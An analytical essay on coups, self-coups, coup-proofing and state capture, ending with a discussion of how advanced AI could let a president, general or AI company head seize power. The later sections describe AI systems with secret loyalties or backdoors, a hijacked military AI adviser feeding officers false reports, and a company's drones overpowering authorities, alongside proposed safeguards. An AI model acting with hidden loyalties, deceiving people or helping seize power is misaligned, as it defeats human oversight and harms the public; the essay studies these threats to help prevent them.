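In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were abandoning them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment. The coup failed even though the high-level officers supported it, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, so the case also counts against any simple rule about starting position.

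Controlling a broadcaster is not enough either. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers seized the state broadcaster and other media but failed to kill or capture President Erdoğan. He addressed the country through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. A captain with AI that could imitate the chief of staff's voice might gain some of his authority, as he might by capturing a radio station, but perhaps only until the real chief of staff replied.

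Singh's statistical evidence for coordination is weaker than his case studies. It relies on two factors that correlate with success, the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups, and Sutton points out that higher rank may simply bring more force. Singh's comparison with colonels only partly answers this objection, because generals can also give orders to colonels. The Strategy Bridge adds that a convincing message may depend on existing conditions, such as widespread contempt for the government. In Ghana in 1967, the plotters controlled the message, but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them anyway.

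There is also evidence that physical control matters in a coup. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that success was more likely when the plotters captured the sitting leader. This fits both accounts, because a captured leader can neither command loyal troops nor address the public, even by video call. Part of the association may also run the other way, since plotters who are already winning can capture the leader more easily.

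*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) combines force and authority in a model of coups as a coordination problem among elites. A participant's weight comes from arms, command and proximity. Extra people add nothing by themselves, so Capozza writes that "a mass mob is not a small coup". A thousand armed protesters in a provincial town might count for less than one guard commander who sleeps next door to the president. Having only some of these advantages may not be enough. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, had office and proximity when he attempted a coup in 1962, but Powell and Thyne report that he failed because he could not win support throughout the military.

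If Capozza is right, an actor's starting resources include relationships that nobody can buy quickly, although these would matter less if AI could replace soldiers.

### Why success rates can mislead

The success rates of 76% and 29% cover only the officers who attempted a coup. Thousands of others weighed their chances and decided against it, or never considered it. If people attempt a coup only when they expect to win, the success rate reflects their choice of moment as much as the strength of their position.

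The condition for joining a coup also applies to starting one. A plotter who would gain b from success and lose k from failure should act only if the chance of success is above k/(b + k). *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu, 2024) treats the gain and loss as roughly equal, which makes the minimum chance 50%. That is close to the 49.9% success rate among 491 attempts since 1950. Attempts are rare, occurring in about 4% of country-years. But nobody has measured what plotters stand to gain or lose. The average success rate should also be above the minimum, because some plotters will have much better odds than they need.

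Capozza avoids this second problem by assuming that plotters act as soon as the odds justify the risk. Their chances at launch are then close to the lowest they would accept, so the success rate measures their ratio of risk to reward instead of the strength of the governments they attack. Capozza argues that this explains why about half of all coups succeed, why the rate has barely changed as attempts have become rarer, and why it is highest for actors with the least firepower. The assumption fits a plot that slowly gains members better than one that waits for the president to travel abroad, because the trip may raise the odds well above that minimum overnight.

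The success rate of coups may also vary more than Baker and colleagues suggest when they call it comparatively stable over the long run. Powell and Thyne report an average of 48% across the years they studied, but in their data 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, while Pew Research Center (2017) reported that only a quarter of the 24 attempts since 2010 had. With so few attempts, the rate could change this much by chance, and the two counts may define a coup differently.

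If people attempt only the coups that are likely to succeed, success rates can hide the advantage of a better starting position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders and outsiders each get 100 opportunities to stage a coup. Insiders have an 80% chance of success on 20 of them and a 20% chance on the rest. Outsiders have an 80% chance on only 2 and a 5% chance on the rest. If nobody acts on odds below 50%, both groups succeed in 80% of their attempts, and position appears to make no difference. If they acted on every opportunity, insiders would succeed 32% of the time and outsiders 6.5%. The advantage shows up in the number of attempts, which is ten times higher for insiders.

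Elite officers could also succeed much more often than combat officers even if both had identical forces, simply because elite officers waited for better odds. If elite officers act as soon as their odds reach 76.4%, they must stand to lose about 3.2 times as much from failure as they would gain from success. For combat officers who act at 29%, the ratio is about 0.4. These ratios are not absurd, since a defence minister already has an office, an income and influence to lose, while a captain who wins goes from obscurity to running a country.

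Unrecorded failures could widen the gap further. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours, because reporters often miss them and governments sometimes invent them. If a president quietly dismisses a disloyal chief of staff before any troops move, nobody records a failed elite coup, whereas a captain may be more likely to fail in public.

Even so, starting position probably matters. Elite officers carried out about 146 of the 229 successful coups in Albrecht and colleagues' data, although they can only have been a small fraction of all officers. Counting successes per officer avoids the problem of who chooses to try, because officers who never try are still counted. If insiders were no more capable than outsiders and also demanded better odds before trying, they should have staged fewer successful coups per head, but they staged far more. The difference could also reflect motive, since insiders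 may want power more or fear a purge more, or selection, since armies do not choose their chiefs of staff at random.

So the 76% and 29% are reasonable guides to how an attempt will turn out once it has begun, at least in the kinds of countries where coups have been common. The gap between them doesn't measure how much promotion would improve a given officer's chances. In the simplest contest formula, the gap would correspond to an eightfold advantage in resources, but because of selection, it can't be used to set anyone's capability threshold.

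Researchers have tried to separate the two effects statistically. Zhu estimates the decision to attempt a coup and its outcome together. Baker and colleagues distinguish how desirable a coup is from how feasible it is, and let different features of a country affect each. Their model assumes that an attempt happens whenever the potential participants would benefit from success, however strong the government is. This makes the two parts easier to estimate, but it leaves out the caution that Capozza and Zhu consider central.

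The selection argument implies that if new AI models improved every plotter's odds, more plotters would be willing to act, and the success rate might stay near one half. The danger would appear as a rise in coup attempts. Attempts have fallen from around a dozen a year in the 1970s to four or five a year in the 2010s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*.

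### Leaders who are already in office

If everyone carries on as normal, a president who tries to stay in power illegally often succeeds, whereas a general attempting a coup fails. Officials keep processing the president's orders and soldiers keep guarding his palace. Anyone who wants to stop him has to persuade others to act too, which is the same coordination problem that protects governments from coups.

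Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups, so the evidence on them comes from other datasets. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, lists 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022, defined as rapid, illegitimate moves by sitting leaders to keep or extend their power. He distinguishes these from incumbent takeovers, which proceed by small and partly legal steps, although the two categories overlap. Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup use a broader definition and count 495 incumbent takeovers. Their definition, quoted in Zhu (2024), *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, covers any event in which a ruling executive "significantly reduces the formal and/or informal constraints on his/her power". It excludes failed attempts to weaken those constraints, so the 495 cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

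Zhu counts only leaders who tried to stay in office beyond their original term by unconstitutional means, including ones that were formally legal but defeated the purpose of the limit on that term. He found 83 attempts from 1945 to 2023, and 64 of them (77%) succeeded.

| Who tried | Dataset | Attempts | Success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite | Albrecht and colleagues | 191 | 76.4% | Holding power for ten days |
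| Other officers | Albrecht and colleagues | 286 | 29% | Holding power for ten days |
| Soldiers or civilians inside the state | Powell and Thyne | 457 | 49.7% | Holding power for seven days |
| Leaders already in office | Zhu | 83 | 77% | Staying beyond the original term |

The similar figures for sitting leaders and elite officers are probably a coincidence, because an officer who removes a president in a night is doing something different from a leader who abolishes a term limit. Zhu also treats an election in which the leader wins more than 90% of the vote as evidence of a self-coup, and such cases are successes almost by definition. The failed self-coups he counts include Sukarno's attempt to become president of Indonesia for life in 1963 and Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 US election. The figures may also leave out leaders who never openly tried because they expected the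 courts and the army to refuse.

The date of Peru's self-coup depends on the definition. In 1992, President Alberto Fujimori dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. These actions made the term "self-coup" famous, but Zhu counts the case only from the following year, when a new constitution allowed Fujimori to stand for re-election. The events of 1992 seem more important for the question of who can seize a state, because they removed the legislature's power to stop Fujimori, whether or not he later extended his time in office.

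Leaders who use their office to extend their rule can still lose power. In Niger, President Tandja dissolved a court that opposed his plan for a third term and held a referendum to approve the plan, but a coup removed him in 2010. Zhu expected leaders who had extended their own terms to stay in power longer than those who had taken it by coup. He found no significant difference after excluding leaders who lasted less than 180 days, but this exclusion could hide a difference in how often leaders fell quickly.

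### Coup-proofing

Coup-proofing refers to measures that make a coup harder to organise or less likely to succeed. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of coup-proofing in the Middle East is early and influential. De Bruin has studied one form, counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up armed forces outside the regular army to keep the army in check.

These measures work against each of the advantages in Capozza's model. If there is a second army with its own commanders, the general no longer controls most of the arms. Appointing relatives or members of a trusted community to key posts weakens his command, because his subordinates may owe more to the president than to him. A presidential guard takes away his proximity to the president. Matthews finds that plotters are less likely to capture the leader when the government has created such a guard in advance.

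A presidential guard can make a coup harder by more than its size suggests. Suppose a general needs four of the ten regular brigades near the capital to join him. If the president adds a guard of two brigades that will certainly fight, the general may need six. More importantly, each brigade commander now expects resistance and knows that the others expect it too. A commander who would have joined at a 60% chance of success may stay in barracks when the chance falls to 40%, which lowers the chance further for everyone else.

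Measures meant to prevent a coup can also provoke one. Idi Amin overthrew Uganda's president, Milton Obote, in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from command. Capozza argues that terror protects governments when it is selective but topples them when it is indiscriminate, presumably because officers who expect to be purged whatever they do have little to lose by joining a plot.

Some governments are harder to overthrow because of how they share power. Zhu reports that military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years but more than 22% of coup attempts, while regimes with a dominant party account for 22.6% of country-years but only 16.7% of attempts. Zhu attributes the difference to distrust among the officers who rule together in military regimes, and to dominant parties having their own rules for succession and keeping the army aligned with them.

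Coup-proofing raises the AI capability a general would need to seize power, but it may lower the capability a president would need. A guard that answers only to the president can keep a rebellious brigade out of the palace, but it can also close a parliament or surround a court. Coup-proofing has often already removed the officers who might have refused an illegal order.

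## How private wealth captures a state

A person with money but no troops or public office can gain power over a government by paying the people who run it. This is a form of state capture, in which private actors use illicit payments or control of officials to shape a state's laws and decisions to their own advantage. Of the five actors, the head of an AI company is probably best placed to try this, because a lone person has too little to offer and a general or president already controls part of the state.

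The concept of state capture comes from the former Soviet bloc in the 1990s, where governments were selling state property and rewriting their laws at the same time. *Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) defined it as private payments to officials to shape laws, decrees and regulations. The paper distinguished this from influence, where firms shaped the same rules without paying, and from administrative corruption, where firms paid officials to bend existing rules.

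Hellman and Kaufmann explain in *State Capture in Transition* that a firm engages in administrative corruption when it pays a politician to exempt it from a regulation, however large the bribe. A bribe that changes the regulation itself is state capture, even if it is much smaller.

Lawful lobbying is hard to distinguish from capture. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, argues that lobbying can help lawmakers by warning them of effects they did not foresee, but that it looks more corrupt when lobbyists rely on money rather than evidence, or meet policymakers in private. The law can't always settle whether lobbying is capture, because people who have captured a state can legalize their own conduct. Hellman and Kaufmann therefore count some legal lobbying and campaign finance as capture, although this fits awkwardly with their original requirement that payments be illicit.

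Unlike a coup, which openly removes the executive, capture usually leaves the executive in place and works through it. Capture also has no single day on which it succeeds or fails.

### What firms bought after communism

Hellman and colleagues measured state capture using a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. The survey asked managers whether their business had been directly and significantly affected by private payments to officials in parliament, the executive, the criminal or civil courts, the central bank or political parties. They took the share of affected firms as each country's level of capture. The survey also identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

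Large, older firms that had inherited their ties to the state held most of the influence. Captor firms were more often new private companies that competed against those older firms and had weaker ties and less secure property. New firms with poorly protected property rights were almost twice as likely to become captors as those with better protection.

Hellman and Kaufmann report that in countries where capture was common, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to have gained more secure property rights. Where capture was rare, captor firms had few advantages. The survey cannot fully show that bribes caused the growth, because fast-growing firms also have more money for bribes.

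Capture hurt other firms. In high-capture countries, the business sector grew less than half as fast as in low-capture ones. Even the captors may have gained only relative to other local firms. If they had grown exactly twice as fast as those firms, and the whole sector exactly half as fast as in low-capture countries, they would have grown more slowly than the average firm in a low-capture country.

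These results suggest that money can replace some of the advantages of position, at a price that depends on the country. In the earlier bottleneck example, buying access lowered a wealthy outsider's threshold from 36 to 8. A high-capture country resembles that example because its officials sell access. In a low-capture country, the same money would buy much less access, so the outsider's threshold would stay closer to 36.

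The advantages that firms bought were also limited. Hellman and colleagues describe officials selling them "a la carte", such as protection for one firm's property. Buying a favourable decree gives a firm much less power than controlling the government that issued it. The survey could not have detected such control, because it counted how many firms were affected by capture and did not measure any one firm's power.

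### The Guptas in South Africa

The Gupta family got much further in South Africa during Jacob Zuma's presidency, from 2009 to 2018. The Zondo Commission, a judicial inquiry, heard more than 300 witnesses about the Gupta brothers and their associates. It concluded that "state capture has been established", as Engineering News reported in *Graft probe makes damning findings against top officials*.

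The Guptas started with money, companies and access to Zuma, but they held no public office and commanded no troops. According to TimesLIVE's *State capture report* (2022), the commission found that Zuma would have done "anything that the Guptas wanted him to do for them". The Citizen reported that Zondo thought the brothers had recognised this in Zuma's character. Zuma also had a motive, according to Dávid-Barrett, because past corruption scandals had left him in need of protection from prosecution.

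Through Zuma, the family gained influence over appointments. The Zondo Commission's *The Public Funds Diverted to the Gupta Enterprise* covers the Guptas' advance knowledge of who would become sports minister. The more profitable appointments were at state-owned companies. The Mail & Guardian's *How the Guptas captured Transnet* (2022) describes how the family took over the board and top management of Transnet, the public freight operator, and weakened its internal controls. Zuma, two cabinet members and leaders of the governing party, the African National Congress (ANC), helped to get the family's candidates appointed. Zondo also found that the government had ceded control of Eskom, the electricity company, to the Guptas and the people they wanted there.

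The captors also had to deal with officials who might expose them. Dávid-Barrett explains that the tax authority threatened them because it could investigate the gap between their declared income and their spending. Under a new commissioner, Tom Moyane, the agency lost long-serving staff and the units that checked whether people were paying their taxes. Zuma also removed the head of the national prosecuting authority, Mxolisi Nxasana.

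The commission estimated that state capture had tainted more than 57 billion rand of public money, of which at least 15.5 billion went to the Guptas, according to the Mail & Guardian's *R57-billion* (2022). Most of it came from Transnet and Eskom.

Parliament was slow to respond. The Zondo Commission's *State Capture Established* explains that the ANC's large majority let the party control oversight of the government. In September 2016, parliament rejected an opposition motion to set up a special committee, and it was May 2017 before one of its existing committees agreed to hold an inquiry.

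Other institutions stayed outside the family's control. In November 2016 Thuli Madonsela, who held the independent office of Public Protector, published a report directing the government to set up what became the Zondo Commission. Banks closed the Guptas' accounts (discussed in the Financial and Fiscal Commission's 2022 summary of the Zondo Commission's final report). The Guptas' associates also tried to capture the National Treasury, but did not gain the control they had at Transnet. In December 2017, the ANC elected Cyril Ramaphosa as its leader. Zuma resigned as president two months later, and the Guptas fled to Dubai.

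The Guptas' power depended heavily on President Jacob Zuma, whose party, the ANC, could replace him. Their money had bought the use of his office only for as long as he held it. A party election, a resignation and a public inquiry were enough to end this arrangement, so it was not a takeover of the state. But these ordinary means took years to work, and might have failed if the family had also controlled the Public Protector and the ANC's choice of leader.

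### Capture beyond lawmaking

Much of what happened at Transnet and Eskom concerned contracts and appointments, so it might count only as administrative corruption under the 2000 definition. The term "state capture" has since widened, and Ismail (2025) reports that it now generally refers to high-level corruption in which the executive colludes closely with a narrow group outside the state, usually wealthy businesspeople.

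Dávid-Barrett divides capture into three "pillars": making laws and policies, carrying them out, and disabling the institutions that hold power to account. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government concentrated on lawmaking and on disabling those institutions, using its two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution, restrict the constitutional court and change how judges are appointed. The Guptas worked mainly on how policies were carried out and on disabling some accountability institutions. In a democracy, captors may have to weaken the courts, auditors or media before they can change the constitution.

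Control over appointments is useful partly because it leaves little evidence. Officials who owe their jobs to a patron often work out what the patron wants without being told. Some governments keep officials in "acting" roles so that they have to keep proving their loyalty to stay. An investigator who looked only for bribes or written orders could miss most of this influence.

Dávid-Barrett also distinguishes capture led by business from capture led by politicians, though she finds the two are often hard to tell apart. In Russia, wealthy businesspeople known as oligarchs began the capture by gaining control of the sale of state property. Once Vladimir Putin became president, he decided which of them would keep benefiting. Their money had helped them shape the state, but it did not protect them from its president. An AI company that helped a politician into power might face the same problem,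 unless the politician still needed it.

### What carries over to AI companies

Governments may come to depend on AI companies much more than South Africa depended on the Guptas. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, argue that a company could dictate terms and resist regulation if it controlled AI that governments and critical systems depend on. Suppose a tax office runs on one company's models and would need two years to replace them. The company could oppose a new law by threatening to raise its prices or withdraw its service, without bribing anyone. The Guptas could not threaten the state in this way, because it could give their contracts to somebody else.

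Stead and Hobbs call a recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot". It may be a warning about dependence, but an open dispute is poor evidence of capture, because a captured department would have less reason to quarrel with its supplier.

Scarce computing power could make governments more dependent on the companies that supply it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. No company dominates all of these markets. An AI developer that rents its computers depends on their owner, who depends on Nvidia, which depends on chip manufacturers. These companies limit each other's power unless they cooperate or one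 comes to own several stages of the supply chain.

Political spending would give AI companies a more familiar form of influence. Kaufmann's analysis of a 2004 survey of firms in 104 countries suggested that capture was low in Scandinavia and much higher in many other countries, including the United States. In rich countries generally, ordinary bribery was fairly rare but capture, including quasi-legal forms, was common. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that weak US rules on lobbying and campaign finance have undermined Congress's ability to do its job. If he is right, AI companies could gain a great deal of political influence in the United States without breaking the law.

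None of this shows that any AI company has captured a government. Dávid-Barrett draws on Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who argue against inferring capture from a policy's beneficiaries, because policies often have unintended effects. They require evidence that the industry meant to shift the policy and that its actions caused the shift. By that standard, a large market share or a favourable law is not enough to show capture.

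Stead and Hobbs use the term "asymmetric advantage" for cases in which an actor combines AI with something else and so gains more from it than others do. One example is a government that combines AI with its security services to repress its citizens. Another is a developer that makes its AI widely available but keeps almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works.

The developer in that example doesn't need exclusive access to better models. In the earlier contest formula, equally good AI on both sides leaves the attacker's chances unchanged. But if everyone pays the same company for that AI, its resources grow with every sale. It could use the money to buy access, hire officials or fund campaigns. This advantage wouldn't show up in a comparison of the models available to each side.

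### Whether competition and law are enough

Hellman and Kaufmann consider competition one of the most effective remedies for capture. The Baltic countries, Slovenia and Slovakia opened their markets and politics to competition and did better than Russia and Ukraine. Hellman and colleagues estimated that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce capture by 15 to 30 percentage points.

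AI companies face competition from one another. Several sell powerful models, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that disliked one supplier's terms could switch to another if it had kept its systems easy to move. Rival companies also have a reason to expose a competitor that gets special treatment. The Guptas' rivals for state contracts had the same reason, but some of the people who awarded the contracts owed their jobs to the family.

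Market competition alone may not prevent state capture, however. The firms that bought laws in the 1990s were often newcomers under pressure from established rivals, so competition gave them a reason to pay. An AI company losing to a larger one might also seek the state's help. Downloadable models solve only part of the problem, because running them at scale still requires the same scarce chips and data centres. Hellman and Kaufmann think political and economic competition is probably necessary but unlikely to be sufficient, and also recommend rules on political finance, public contracts and conflicts of interest.

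The law will probably constrain AI companies in rich democracies more than it constrained the post-communist oligarchs. Post-communist governments were rewriting their basic rules on property and markets, often with weak courts and few established checks. A US company operates under long-standing laws and a government that can investigate, tax or prosecute it. But the rules for AI itself are new, and the first versions may last for decades. AI companies therefore have a chance to shape those rules before they settle, much as post-communist firms could shape the rules on property and markets.

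The biggest difference may be in what the companies want. The firms in the 1999 survey sought profits and protection, and the Guptas mostly sought contracts. Few of them had an obvious reason to rule. An AI company with the same aims might capture its regulators and go no further. A takeover becomes a danger when the company's head also wants political power, or fears losing everything if a hostile government takes office. Dávid-Barrett describes this fear among corrupt rulers, who hold on to power partly because losing it would expose them to prosecution.

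### Whether capture has a threshold

Capture is mostly a matter of degree. Hellman and colleagues measured it as a percentage of firms, and Dávid-Barrett suggests calling it strong when it benefits a wide and complex network and weak when the beneficiaries are few or confined to one sector. Hellman and Kaufmann report that captor firms gained much only in high-capture countries. This could mean there is a threshold at which the market for favours becomes large enough to be worth using, but they divide countries into only two groups, too few to show whether the gains rise suddenly or gradually.

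A takeover requires something more definite, which is that others can no longer reverse it by ordinary means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five institutions could each end a capture, and that each has an independent 20% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds within a year is:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If the captors disable three of the institutions, the chance of reversing the capture falls to 36%. It is 20% with one institution left and zero with none. The captors' hold becomes more secure with each institution they disable, but it becomes irreversible only when they disable the last one.

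Real institutions depend on one another, which could make the change more abrupt. In South Africa, the Public Protector's report led to the commission. If Zuma had controlled her office, the commission might never have existed. An auditor's findings also do little if the prosecutor ignores them. A state could therefore lose most of its ability to resist when captors take over one or two important offices, even if the others remain independent.

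The line between capture and takeover depends on the period chosen and how unlikely reversal must be within it. For example, capture could count as a takeover when the chance of reversing it within five years is below 10%. If the one remaining independent court had a 20% chance of reversing it each year, the chance over five years would be 67%, so this would not be a takeover. If the court's chance were only 2% a year, the five-year chance would be just under 10%, and it would count as one. The court would exist in both cases, so checking whether a country has courts and elections would not distinguish them.

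Gradual capture also lowers the capability threshold. Suppose a company slowly increased its share of all resources from 10% to 30% through profits, government contracts and friendly officials. In the contest formula, the multiplier it needs for an even chance would fall from 9 to about 2.3. The company might do this without attempting a takeover or using a more capable model. A threshold calculated from its starting resources would then be far too high.

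## What AI can replace for a president, a general, a company head or an outsider

The Guptas kept their hold on South Africa only while Zuma, his ministers and the boards of state companies cooperated. Every ruler depends on such cooperation. In their Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence, and that a few people are much better placed than others to take advantage.

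### How AI could remove a check on power

Carrying out an order can take many people. If a president wants to close a newspaper illegally, a minister has to sign the order, a police chief has to pass it on, and officers have to stand at the door. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal order needs 20 people to comply, and that each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all of them comply is:

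0.9²⁰ = 12%

If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the 20 officials, the chance that everyone obeys rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Real officials watch one another, so one refusal can set off others, and a president can sometimes dismiss whoever refuses and ask the next person. Still, AI could weaken the check without replacing everyone.

Whether AI could do all this work depends on its cost as well as its skill. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a leading company could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock. For physical work, it cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run, a cost that could fall below $1 as production grows.

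The last step concerns loyalty, which a ruler has to earn from soldiers and can lose. An AI system's loyalty depends largely on how its developers train it, so whoever controls the training could make it loyal to one person. After a coup, the new ruler could even use such systems to replace the allies who helped. Allies who foresaw this would have a reason to refuse to help while the plotter still needed them.

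Forethought describes three ways AI could weaken the check. Under singular loyalty, AI systems openly obey one person or small group above the law or the institution. For example, a popular president might order AI systems across the government to put his instructions first and do little to verify that they are legal. Under secret loyalty, a system appears to serve its users but works for someone else. Under exclusive access, only a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else's, and they could use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

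One of these can lead to another. A company head could tell openly obedient AI researchers to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models. If those models then did worse work for everybody else, he would also have exclusive access to their full abilities.

### What the argument assumes

The AI that Forethought has in mind would surpass top human experts at weapons development, planning, hacking, persuasion and public administration, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. Hacking, the ability seen in the Hugging Face incident, is only one of these skills.

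Some routes also require the armed forces to have already adopted autonomous weapons. A plotter could then use weapons that openly obey him, that are secretly loyal to him, or that he has hacked. Secretly building a private force would not require this, nor would using AI to assist an ordinary coup or self-coup.

The argument applies to democracies and autocracies. It doesn't assume that one developer leads the field, although the risk would be much higher if one did. It also doesn't require developers to have solved the problem of making AI do what they intend, because a plotter only has to believe that his systems are loyal.

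Davidson compared the actors in episode 46 of the AXRP podcast (August 2025). He expected AI to become good at persuasion before strategic planning, because training data contain many conversations that show what persuades people and far fewer clear examples of which political plans work. If he is right, AI may help politicians before it helps people who need a brilliant plan.

### The head of government

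A head of government already has lawful authority over the officials whom AI would replace, but may not be able to make them break the law. To solve this problem, the AI would have to be obedient and competent at ordinary work, but it might not have to be much cleverer than the officials. Davidson told AXRP that a president with a loyal robot army would not need a genius adviser, because the strategy would be obvious.

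Such a president could also openly insist, during a crisis with a rival power, that military AI obey the commander-in-chief as soldiers do. Davidson thinks that robots obeying the president without checks would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text rules it out.

AI could help a head of government even if the army didn't use it. Governments often lack the staff to use all their lawful powers. Suppose a tax office is allowed to audit anyone but can manage only 1,000 audits a year. A president who wanted it to audit every opposition donor would have to get officials to drop other work, and some would object. With AI, the office could audit every donor in the country, and the president would need only a few loyal people to choose which cases to pursue. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to make this kind of selective enforcement easier.

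Armies may be slow to hand weapons over to AI. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that the potential value of US Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, but the department buys AI for work such as intelligence analysis and logistics, which does not replace soldiers. Forethought replies that competition between militaries will speed up adoption, and that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

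A partly automated army could also be enough for a president. Two automated brigades loyal to the president would protect him as the two-brigade guard did in the earlier example, and nobody could persuade them to stay in barracks.

Giving everyone equally good AI would not solve this problem, because the president's advantage comes from deciding whom the government's systems obey. As Davidson pointed out on the AXRP podcast, other people cannot simply install their own AI on the army's robots.

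Training the systems to refuse illegal orders would help more, and Forethought recommends it. This is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when two authorities each claim to have the law on their side. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, also worried that AI could enforce the law too well, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem. Once a government has automated its army, the way the software was built will determine whom it obeys in a crisis, whether or not anyone made that choice carefully.

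A president would still need other people's cooperation to put the AI systems in place. Procurement officers buy them, engineers set their instructions, and legislators fund them. But AI makes this cooperation matter earlier, when people may not recognize what they are helping to do. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd knows what he is refusing, but an official who approves new software two years earlier may see only a faster way to process forms.

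Fewer people can object when a leader has already subdued the courts and the legislature. Davidson considers China and Russia at very large risk because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps.

### The general

A general has troops but needs the rest of the army to join him or stand aside. Officers mostly join the side they expect to win, so AI that shapes their expectations could help him more than AI that fights.

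In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. A few senior officers with access to the best hacking tools take control of it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Singh's plotters use telephone calls and a radio station for the same purpose.

The trick depends on officers trusting a single system and having no quick way to check its output. If half of them used another company's AI adviser, the two sets of advice would conflict. The president could also appear on television, as Erdoğan did in 2016.

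Holding power is harder than seizing it. Davidson mentioned on AXRP that military rulers in Ghana handed power back to a more democratic government because dissatisfaction was so widespread. A junta with AI that could run the ministries and the economy would depend less on public cooperation. That would take much more capable AI than the coup itself, so the AI capability a general needs to hold the capital for ten days could be far below what he needs for a lasting takeover.

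Automation could also make a general weaker. Suppose he commands 10,000 soldiers who trust him, and the army replaces 8,000 of them with robots that take orders only from the president. He now has personal influence over only 2,000 soldiers, and the president has gained a force that will fight the general. Forethought suggests putting small groups of autonomous weapons under many junior officers, so that senior commanders could use them only through human subordinates. This would check both the general and the president.

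### The company head

The head of a leading AI company has the best models, a large amount of computing power and skilled staff, but no troops and no lawful power over the state. Arms manufacturers are in a similar position, and Davidson told AXRP that he knew of none that had used its weapons to stage a coup. He said this was because weapons need soldiers to operate them and because governments buy from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and an AI company far ahead of its rivals might design most of the weapons.

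A company head can't openly demand the army's loyalty, so he would need either AI systems that are secretly loyal to him or a force of his own. A secret loyalty would have to go undetected even by tests that nobody has invented yet, because, as Davidson noted, a new test could expose it five years later if someone had kept a copy of the model. The company's general-purpose model would also have to pass the loyalty on to hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors and the armed forces checked the designs.

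Banerjee and Aarne distinguish secret loyalties from basic backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. They considered basic backdoors already feasible, but judged that models at the time lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to work secretly for someone across many settings. Among company insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

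Building a private force would avoid the army's checks. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates its own research and then its factories. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the factories make small drones that overpower the authorities. This route probably needs the most capable AI, because the AI has to do years of research and manufacturing in months, before anyone can stop the company.

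A model's refusals offer little protection against the person who controls its training. The model may also fail to detect that it is helping with a power grab, since lobbying is legal and software flaws must be found before they can be fixed. Forethought therefore recommends reviewing usage records across many sessions and adopting security measures that apply even to the most senior executives.

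Filan suggested that a company head who can train a model to hide its loyalty to him should also be deterred by the possibility that it is hiding a loyalty to something else. Davidson was not convinced, because he expected companies to deploy their models widely despite that risk. But he accepted on AXRP that an executive who took the risk seriously would be slower to push such a model into the armed forces.

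Rival companies may be a better check. Davidson suggested that two companies' models could audit each other, or that one company's AI could control a robot while another's could shut it down. This works less well if one company pulls far ahead, because its rivals may not be able to detect what is hidden in its models.

### Selective access and Project Glasswing

Forethought accepts that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries. But some capabilities are dangerous to release, so companies have to choose who gets them.

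Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it let about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to search their own software for vulnerabilities. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June and that Anthropic was expanding the programme.

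A year earlier, Forethought had recommended a very similar approach, sharing powerful hacking capabilities first with those who secure critical systems. The objection is that Anthropic, a private company, decides without public rules who can defend themselves first, and the organisations it leaves out stay exposed for longer.

Jili (2026) argues in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* that models such as Mythos raise questions about institutional capacity as well as access. A government might receive the model but lack the engineers to fix the flaws it finds.

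The partners' advantage may have been modest. In a June review, Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them. In *mythos*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Gellis call the model useful but "not magical". The advantage was also brief, because in June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards.

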